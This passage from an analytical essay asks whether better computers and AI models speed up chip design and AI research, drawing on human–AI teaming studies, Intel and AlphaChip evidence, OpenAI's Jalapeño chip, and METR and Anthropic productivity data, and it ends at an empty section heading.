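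On average, then, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The two analyses agree on this, although they share almost no experiments. Results varied a lot around these averages, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that some disappointing results were never published.

In one study from the first analysis, people and an AI working together did better than either alone at one task but not at another. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule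 the computer. Across all the earlier experiments, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

If this pattern holds, giving a person the final say on a task will worsen the results as computers get better at it. A trial in Sánchez's review fits this. Doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions later work with better results, including a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI, each case should go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to both.

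Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even if people were perfectly rational about their own abilities. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers forecasters whose probabilities are accurate, in the sense that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning several forecasts into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the worst forecaster, unless the rule essentially always follows the same forecaster.

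The reason is that accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to accuracy in disagreements. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 95% chance, and 95 of them happen. A less confident partner might have disagreed only on the other five. A rule that follows the more confident forecaster then gets every disagreement wrong. If the roles are reversed in another set of cases, the rule can be less accurate overall than either forecaster. The theorem has an exception for a partner who steps in only when certain.

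Partners can avoid this problem by learning when each tends to be right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the earlier averages. It found tentative evidence that human–AI teams tended to do better when people found out whether their decisions had been correct. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains over the better partner when people got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Engineers get this kind of feedback, because simulations and finished chips expose many of their mistakes.

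Chip design also differs from most of these experiments in how the partners share the work. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the first analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. In the layout example, the computer does one job and the engineer does others. Only three of the earlier experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. In the newer experiments, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both the person alone and the better partner, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this. Their 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, and designing a modern processor is surely one of those.

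Most of this research only indirectly supports the premise that stronger computers help people design better ones, because it compares people with and without an AI rather than people with stronger and weaker computers. Being free to refuse a computer's help doesn't guarantee that a stronger computer will be more useful, so a defender of the argument for accelerating progress has to show that each stronger computer shortens the design process, even after counting the time spent on errors and checking.

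### New computers that lose old abilities

A new computer can be worse than the last at some tasks and still speed up the loop. Suppose the successor to the computer that cut design time to 14.5 hours is half as fast at layout, which now takes an hour, but cuts architecture from ten hours to two. With four hours of checking, the total is seven hours. But a successor that does layout ten times faster and can't run the checking software would push the total back up to about 50 hours.

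Real computers have trade-offs like these. The 64-bit versions of Windows can use far more memory than 16-bit Windows could, but can't run 16-bit programs without extra software. A graphics processor does thousands of similar calculations at once, but is slower than an ordinary processor at a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. People dealt with these losses by adding an emulator, keeping an old machine, or putting both kinds of processor in the same computer. A human-computer unit can include more than one computer, so it may keep an ability that its newest computer lacks.

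Peng and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 1997 by David Wolpert and William Macready, who showed that an optimisation method that does well on one class of problems must do worse on all other possible problems. Nobody will ever want to solve most of those, so a method can do worse on them and still improve on every problem that comes up in chip design. The result also compares methods rather than machines, and a faster machine can run the same method faster on every problem.

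Losses do more damage when nobody notices them. Engineers learn from experience which of a computer's results they need to check, and a new computer with different weaknesses makes some of that knowledge out of date. If the rounds of the loop get shorter, engineers have less time to learn the new weaknesses.

### If intelligence is many abilities

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that the loop will go far. Intelligence covers many abilities that may have little to do with each other, but arguments for runaway progress often treat it as a single quantity, and so assume that a more intelligent machine is better at increasing intelligence. A program that gets better at playing chess, for example, gets no better at writing chess programs. If doing a task and improving at it are separate abilities, a gain in one may never improve the other. In computer design, repeated rounds of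 improvement could perfect layout without helping with architecture.

The early history of AI gives this objection some support. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of attempts to build programs that improve themselves, all of which stalled at a disappointingly low level. Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their designers had chosen. More general programs gained abilities only when somebody programmed them in. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they eventually stalled too.

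Hall also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A system can't learn from limited experience without built-in assumptions about what it will find. Stronger assumptions let it learn faster but restrict what it can learn, so a system that learns fast enough to be useful may have to be narrow.

The argument requires only that the abilities relevant to design improve. A computer doesn't have to write poetry or console a friend to help make a better chip. The chess example is also misleading, because playing chess isn't part of writing a chess program, whereas layout is part of designing a computer. The relevant abilities don't have to improve together or for the same reason. Engineers can improve the layout software one year and the checking software the next, and do whatever the computers still can't.

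Hall answered that narrow learners can together form a general one. Every scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and many become set in their ways, but the scientific community keeps learning because its members start from different assumptions. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs as capable as research scientists, and that any takeoff would therefore be slower than some people imagined. A human-computer unit has an easier start because it already belongs to a community of scientists and engineers.

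Events since 2007 have weakened the evidence from stalled programs. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs language models could help with, and by 2026 a general-purpose model was helping to settle the AdaBoost question. One general kind of training has improved many abilities at once, though unevenly, including some needed for design.

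The objection still has some force, because nobody has a complete list of the abilities that computer design requires. It may require some that seem remote from engineering, such as judging what people will want to do with a computer that doesn't exist yet. As long as computers lack even one essential ability, the loop can speed up but still needs people.

A computer doesn't have to match humans at everything even to displace them. Suppose it produces a slightly worse architecture than an engineer would, but takes a minute instead of ten hours. A team in a hurry might leave the engineer out, even though the engineer is still better at architecture, and spend the time saved on the next design.

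## Do faster computers speed up chip design?

A new processor starts as a written specification and ends as patterns that a factory prints on silicon. In between, engineers choose an architecture and describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines what each part does at every clock tick. Software then does much of the remaining work. Engineers simulate the code to check that it behaves as specified. Layout programs turn the code into many small circuits, place them on the chip and route the wires between them. Timing programs search for critical paths, the slowest routes a signal must travel within one tick, because these limit how fast the chip can run. After the final checks, engineers send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

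Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which needs enormous amounts of computing. Engineers at Intel run more than 273 million batch jobs a week, according to Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance & Throughput*, and a single job can take several days. The premises of aid and return should be most likely to hold in chip design, because the designers' product is also their main tool.

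### The claim that the explosion has already started

In the essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the writer Tim Tyler argues that an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not the ultraintelligent machine Good described. On this view, people and their machines already form such a system, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler expects people to leave this system slowly, reviewing machine-written code less and less often as they come to trust it. Machines would already be doing nearly all the work by the time the last reviewer left, so Tyler expects no sudden speed-up at that point.

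Naam and Vinding start from the same fact but reach a less dramatic conclusion. In the passage Vinding quotes, Naam points out that the percentage growth of Intel and Google slowed as they got larger, which he attributes to negative feedback. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run short of hardware and energy. In his view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the whole economy can.

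All three are right that chip designers need computers, but we can infer little about acceleration from that. Designers also need electricity, yet a second power station next to Intel's offices would not bring the next chip out any sooner. Acceleration depends on the feedback strength, meaning how much the rate of progress changes when the designers' computers get better or worse. Naam's growth figures don't measure this, because a company's revenue also depends on its customers and rivals, and revenue growth can slow while its engineers are speeding up.

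### Intel with the wrong decade's computers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post that was partly a reply to Tyler, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the effect of faster computers on chip design. He asked how much the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, would change if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He also asked how much it would change if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the computing power without learning how the computers were built.

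Yudkowsky guessed that faster computers would speed up chip design very little. A doubling that took 18 months might take 19 with older computers and 17 with newer ones. He doubted that a lack of computing power held Intel's researchers back, and supposed that the company spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers.

Computers that double in power every 18 months become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years. If Yudkowsky was right, a hundredfold improvement in the designers' computers would speed up progress by about 6%, or less than 1% for each doubling. That feedback would be far too weak to matter. He added that he didn't work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

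One commenter objected that 1998 hardware could not simulate a 2008 research chip. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and could easily afford to. He allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

That exception covered much of the work. A commenter called Jed, who had worked for two years in the part of Intel that develops manufacturing processes, explained that engineers need physically realistic simulations to find a chip's critical paths and confirm that their fixes work. Better simulations let them leave a smaller safety margin. When Intel shrinks its circuits, the critical paths change in ways that engineers can't fully predict, so they have to simulate again. Jed said that linking old machines together would not have solved the problem, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once,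 and such software was hard to change.

Jed's other example, which didn't involve simulation, was a colleague's method for watching a running chip through an electron microscope. The colleague wrote much of the software himself and used it to trace serious manufacturing faults that nobody else had been able to explain. Jed thought progress often depended on how quickly people could try new computer tools like this one, and that faster machines helped because they could run software that was easy to write and change, even if it was inefficient.

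When Yudkowsky asked for an estimate, Jed guessed that computers from ten years ahead would let the same designers complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. To be cautious, he assumed that developing new manufacturing processes would not speed up at all, because it takes a lot of physical experiment, much of which a faster computer would not shorten. The manufacturing process also limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Intel could therefore have redesigned chips of the same size very quickly, but this makes little commercial sense. Jed thought it would instead have tried far more radical designs, such as chips in which many more of the transistors work at once.

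Yudkowsky conceded to Jed that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations. He did not withdraw his broader claim that the feedback loop is much weaker when engineers use computers than it would be if researchers ran on computers as software.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky was estimating the pace of the whole industry and Jed the speed of one part of it. Suppose that each generation of chips takes a year of design followed by a year of work on the manufacturing process. If design becomes a hundred times as fast, a generation takes a year and four days instead of two years, so progress almost doubles in speed, and speeding up design further barely helps. If design becomes a hundred times as slow, a generation takes 101 years. Jed expected Intel to settle for simpler and more cautious designs rather than wait that long. Even so,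 taking computers away from designers could slow progress far more than better computers could speed it up, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that the two effects would be about the same size.

Jed's figures were quick guesses by one former employee, who said he had never been a process designer. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports firmer figures for one stage, tape-out. Tape-out took 25 days for Intel's first 65-nanometre processor. It took 10 days for the first processor of the next generation, at 45 nanometres, after Intel had built a high-performance cluster for the job. That is good evidence for the premise of aid, and it also suggests that linking machines together worked better than Jed had implied. But the 15 days saved are less than 3% of an 18-month project.

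Tyler complained instead that the test changed only Intel's own computers. He accepted that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but argued that their larger effects came through people elsewhere who write design software, build monitors, or publish things online that Intel's engineers read. This is a fair point about the premise of return, since most of a new computer's benefit to its designers may reach them through other firms. Including these indirect effects also makes the feedback much harder to measure, because nobody can run a test that gives the whole world computers from another decade.

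### Where the extra computing power goes

Jed said that chip design cycles had stayed about the same length over the decades, even though designers had faster computers. Chips had meanwhile become hundreds of times more complex and much faster. Both changes used up the extra computing power, because engineers have more to simulate and must simulate it more precisely.

Engineers simulate each new chip on computers that contain the previous one, so their computers get faster each round. But if the work also doubles each round, as it did for the design team in the first section, the extra work cancels the extra speed. Intel's records show that its demand for computing rose almost 30-fold as it moved from 45-nanometre to 14-nanometre chips, a period in which it used four successive clusters.

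Progress can therefore stay steady even when computers aid design a great deal. Without better computers, each generation would have taken longer to design than the last, or engineers would have had to build simpler chips. Hanson's objection about computing's steady growth still stands, but it counts against the premise of sustained gains rather than against aid or return. Better tools don't fully explain the steady pace, because the industry also kept hiring more researchers.

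Companies have usually used faster tools to design a bigger chip in the same time, rather than the same chip in less time, because each new manufacturing process gave them more transistors and customers would pay for the result. If manufacturing stopped improving, or if design tools suddenly improved much faster than manufacturing did, designers might use more of the gain to finish sooner. AI may now be improving the tools that quickly.

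### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

The best-known attempt to use AI for chip design is Google's AlphaChip. It decides where to put a chip's large ready-made blocks, such as memories, a task called macro placement. The program places one block at a time and learns by trial and error, using a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which it runs its AI. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in a TPU that taped out in 2020, 15 in another in 2021 and 25 in a third in 2022. AI was thus improving the hardware that AI runs on, but a better TPU does not automatically lead to a better AlphaChip, because the published method trains AlphaChip on graphics processors.

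Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. A group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng published an unfavourable test in 2023. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips first. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip without pre-training had needed 48 hours to come close to the result it could reach in six hours with it. They also objected that Cheng's group had used a twentieth as many parallel processes to gather experience, cut some training short, and tested on older manufacturing technologies.

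Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then ran the tests again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, about ten times as many of those processes as before, longer training and some 7-nanometre designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wiring in seven and a better overall score in six, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. For one of these, AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours, annealing 896, and a commercial program fewer than three.

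In a blind internal comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The software licences forbid Google to publish the details. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the criticisms and in 2024 printed an addendum that upheld the paper. But Cheng and colleagues say that as of November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code.

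The TPU record shows that Google's engineers, who had good reason to be careful, considered the layouts worth using. But the public tests are good evidence that AlphaChip is no better than the best ordinary software on the designs that outsiders can examine. AlphaChip may do better on Google's own designs, which outsiders can't check.

The time placement takes matters more to the loop than who is right. Journalists often report that AlphaChip does in hours what takes human teams months or years. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the human experts needed less than 12 hours for each design, so even an instant answer would have saved them less than half a day. Engineers on a real project may have to repeat placement many times as the design changes, so the total saving could be larger. Neither side has published a figure for how much sooner a whole chip was ready.

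### Agents that design a whole chip

In 2026 researchers began to report AI agents that carry out every stage of chip design. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Twelve hours later it had produced several versions of a complete layout, tested and ready for a factory. They compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

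*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version of the agent had trouble reasoning about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. Some people in the industry also suspected that the underlying models had been trained on published designs for similar processors. The new version designed a less familiar kind of chip, one that speeds up AI models, in 80 hours. In November, *ChipOmni* (2026) described an agent that turned a plain-language specification into the layout of a small computer on a chip, with no human help after the start. The layout passed all the physical checks.

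Compared with doing the same job by hand, these are very large savings. But the ChipOmni layout has about 224,000 basic logic cells, each made of a handful of transistors, while leading processors have tens of billions of transistors. The agents can now handle the industry's easier designs, but the hardest designs keep getting harder, so it is difficult to say how much time the agents would save on those.

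All three agents also stopped at a layout. One way to get further without a factory is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after they buy it. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested improvements to a processor, measured them on an FPGA and used the results to decide what to try next. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop.

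The start-up Architect Labs used the same shortcut for an AI chip called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI produced and verified the design in under two weeks. No factory has made the chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out. The company claims that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per watt as one of Nvidia's small AI computers, but that figure is a projection for a version that exists only as a design.

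### From a finished design to a working chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better test, because it is a real chip and the company has given several dates for it. OpenAI designed it with the chipmaker Broadcom for inference, which means running AI models that are already trained. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026, it said that its own models had helped to get the design to tape-out in nine months. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware in *'This is how AI should be used'* that this had normally taken 18 months to two years.

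The nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out. Tape-out came about 16 months after the first hiring, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026). The first chip came just under 20 months after the initial architecture, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), and the first units came back from the factory in May. Even then, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems running in 2026 and more in 2027, Axios reports in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

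Suppose AI cut the time from code to tape-out from 18 months to nine and changed nothing else. The first chip then arrived after 20 months instead of 29, so doubling the speed of that stage made the project about 45% faster. The first systems were due seven months later, at the end of 2026, which brings the total to 27 months instead of 36, or a third faster. If AI had eliminated those nine months too, the first chip would still have taken 11 months.

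Even these figures may overstate AI's contribution. OpenAI did not also design Jalapeño without AI for comparison. Ho stressed how talented the engineers were, and Broadcom did much of the physical design. On the other hand, the team had no earlier chip to build on and averaged fewer than 100 people.

AI also helped in ways that design time doesn't capture. OpenAI says that AI-assisted optimisation made the chip's matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller than a human design. After the first chips arrived, its models took about 40 hours to raise the speed of a piece of test software from 0.3% to 89% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Both results support the premise of aid, because it covers better computers as well as sooner ones, and work after manufacture is part of producing a useful computer.

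If design does become very fast, companies may use the gain to make more kinds of chips. Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's creators, founded Ricursive Intelligence (2025) to close the loop between AI and chips, and Goldie said at its launch that the "multi-year chip design process is holding back the field". Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Goldie was also saying that if a design took a week, companies could afford custom chips for space, augmented reality and biological computing. Jed had imagined something similar for Intel, with hundreds of times as many designs. Most of these chips would be of little help to the people who design chips.

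Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it can help chip designers by running the AI models they work with, but the help will come late. By August 2026, before OpenAI had deployed the first generation, the second was already at an advanced stage and work on the third had begun, according to Avcıoğlu (2026) in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*. Jalapeño can therefore contribute little to the design of its immediate successor. Because chip projects overlap, a new chip may help designers only in time for the generation after next.

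The designers' AI models improved much sooner than that. During a single chip project, the Jalapeño team went from using a model called o3 to using predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, which could work directly on circuit descriptions and were close to running some of the design tools by themselves. All of this happened on other companies' hardware.

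## Does AI speed up the people who build AI?

Chip designers may wait years to use a chip they designed. AI researchers can use a new model as soon as they finish training it, so each round of the loop should be much shorter than in chip design. Two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), now publish some data on their own rounds.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers and AI researchers range from a 19% slowdown to a 12-fold gain. They cover different workers, years and models, and they measure different things.

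### Time saved, research output and the pace of progress

AI can save a great deal of time on a task and barely change the pace of AI progress. Time saved on a task is how much sooner someone finishes a given piece of work, research output is how much useful research the same team produces in a month, and the pace of AI progress is how quickly AI becomes more capable.

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes coding five times as fast. Coding now takes two hours, so a week's work takes 32 hours instead of 40, and the researcher gets 25% more done.

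Progress speeds up by less than 25%, because research is only one source of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that over the past decade, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware grew 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, a threefold gain. Multiplying the three gains gives roughly 11-fold growth a year in "effective compute", the computing power a company would need to get the same results with its old algorithms.

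If 25% more research makes algorithms improve 25% faster, better algorithms multiply effective compute by almost four each year instead of three, and total effective compute grows 15-fold instead of 11-fold. A year's progress in AI then takes a little under 11 months. On this assumption, a fivefold speed-up in coding increases the pace of progress by about 11%, and the increase would be smaller if researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

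Time saved is easy to confuse with output. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of their work separately from its speed. METR (2026) explains that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. They may be much faster at those tasks without producing much more of value.

### Trials with experienced programmers

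The most reliable way to measure time saved is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

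So people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which matters because many later estimates come from asking them. But the trial is only indirect evidence about whether AI speeds up AI development, because these developers were not building AI models. They also knew their code very well, and the tools were new to some of them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, according to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

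METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who did something else while an AI agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

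These problems get worse as AI gets better, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from it are the first to drop out. Most of the evidence since then comes from the AI companies, which employ the right people to study but have not published comparable experiments.

### What eight times as much code is worth

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic got the figure by tracing merged lines to Claude, and it may be slightly too low because the tracing has gaps. Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Engineers now mostly tell Claude what to write and review the result.

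Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines rather than useful work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what it implies for research output. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The formula has diminishing returns, so each doubling of code raises output by only about 41%.

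Kwa found that the answer does not depend heavily on how easily extra code makes up for other work. If extra code were of little use by itself, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, perhaps 23 times as fast. They would then have much more time for everything else, and output would still rise about 2.75 times. If extra code were a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend more of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up in coding would explain the eightfold increase.

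The calculation is more sensitive to how much of the extra code is useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude needs 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, Anthropic's useful code has risen about 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. Kwa's estimate of the gain in output then falls to about twofold, after allowing for AI helping less with code where mistakes are serious. Engineers may also be writing programs that are fun to make but contribute little to research. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

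To estimate the pace, Kwa used a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt chose the exponents behind these figures by judging how much research depends on people rather than chips, and a small change in the exponents changes the figures a lot.

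### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude extra tasks of little value. It expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because METR's trial had shown how far off such estimates can be.

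Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. Its best guess is that such a gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, whereas the formula Kwa used would give about 2.1 for the same gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

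METR had criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model were reporting an average 12-fold gain in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

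OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents didn't necessarily do three times as much research as the people, since an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would do in one, or on work nobody needs.

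Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But they had far more computing power, so AI may explain only part of the increase. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace to rise less than these measures of activity.

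### Can AI choose the next experiment?

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and a bad choice can waste weeks of scarce computing time. A model that chooses experiments well could speed up research even when coding is no longer the bottleneck.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the original code is. In July 2026, METR raised a related concern about such tests, saying that an agent might solve textbook problems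 well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised.

Anthropic also tested Claude on decisions from real research sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore lose many good decisions too.

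*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful comparison of people and AI at this work. It compared AI models with 24 experts on eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. An expert or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results, so the test compared AI models with people, not with human-computer units.

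Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time the experts and the AI models needed to reach the same score on a problem. If the best expert needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model's ratio was two. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average ratio of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

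The best models' scores on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. But when Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared the quality of the final results, scores had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but their ability to surpass it has improved much more slowly.

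If a laboratory's real problems resembled these, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would be like having chips that ran experiments 2.3 times as fast. Real problems are usually less tidy than the ones Jaffe and Sherburn chose, which fit on one chip and which a program could score within about ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency relative to the experts, who had been able to see the method, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could have been chance.

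The experts also handled random variation better. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as the better AI submissions did. The lack of new components may therefore not mean that AI can't yet supply the ideas research needs. The test may not have called for original ideas, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little to develop one.

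Also, no one had to decide which problem was worth solving. TASTE, a benchmark built by Anthropic, comes closer to testing that decision. The task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People still seem to be better at this part of the job, though the skill is hard to measure because experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

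### Which gains reach the next model

Some of the gains above never reached the people building the next system, so they don't support the premise of return. The TasteVal solutions were answers to test problems, and Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up applied to code for a small model.

Another Anthropic project came closer. Its agents worked on how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between a model trained with poor supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed all the experiments. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, so the company could use little of the result.

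Ordinary repairs to training systems can do more for the next model than repairs to the services customers use. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the system. Within about two hours, Claude had traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes to reduce errors in the service through which customers' programs use Anthropic's models. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, and the benefit went largely to customers.

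Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a more direct case of AI improving the technology it runs on. Genewein and colleagues cite it for finding faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. Training a language model is largely matrix multiplication, so a faster method can cut the cost of training the models that AlphaEvolve uses. People still have to define what counts as better and decide whether to adopt the result. The saving depends on how much of the training the new method affects.

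AI researchers start using new models very soon after building them. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and its staff were already working with the strongest of them in October.

The new models also seem to be more useful to researchers. As staff at Anthropic moved to stronger models, the code merged per person rose to 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Most experiments on people and AI don't compare a stronger model with a weaker one. Some of the rise may come from people learning to use the tools, but Kwa doubts that more verbose code explains much of it, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of the period.

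### How much faster AI progress has become

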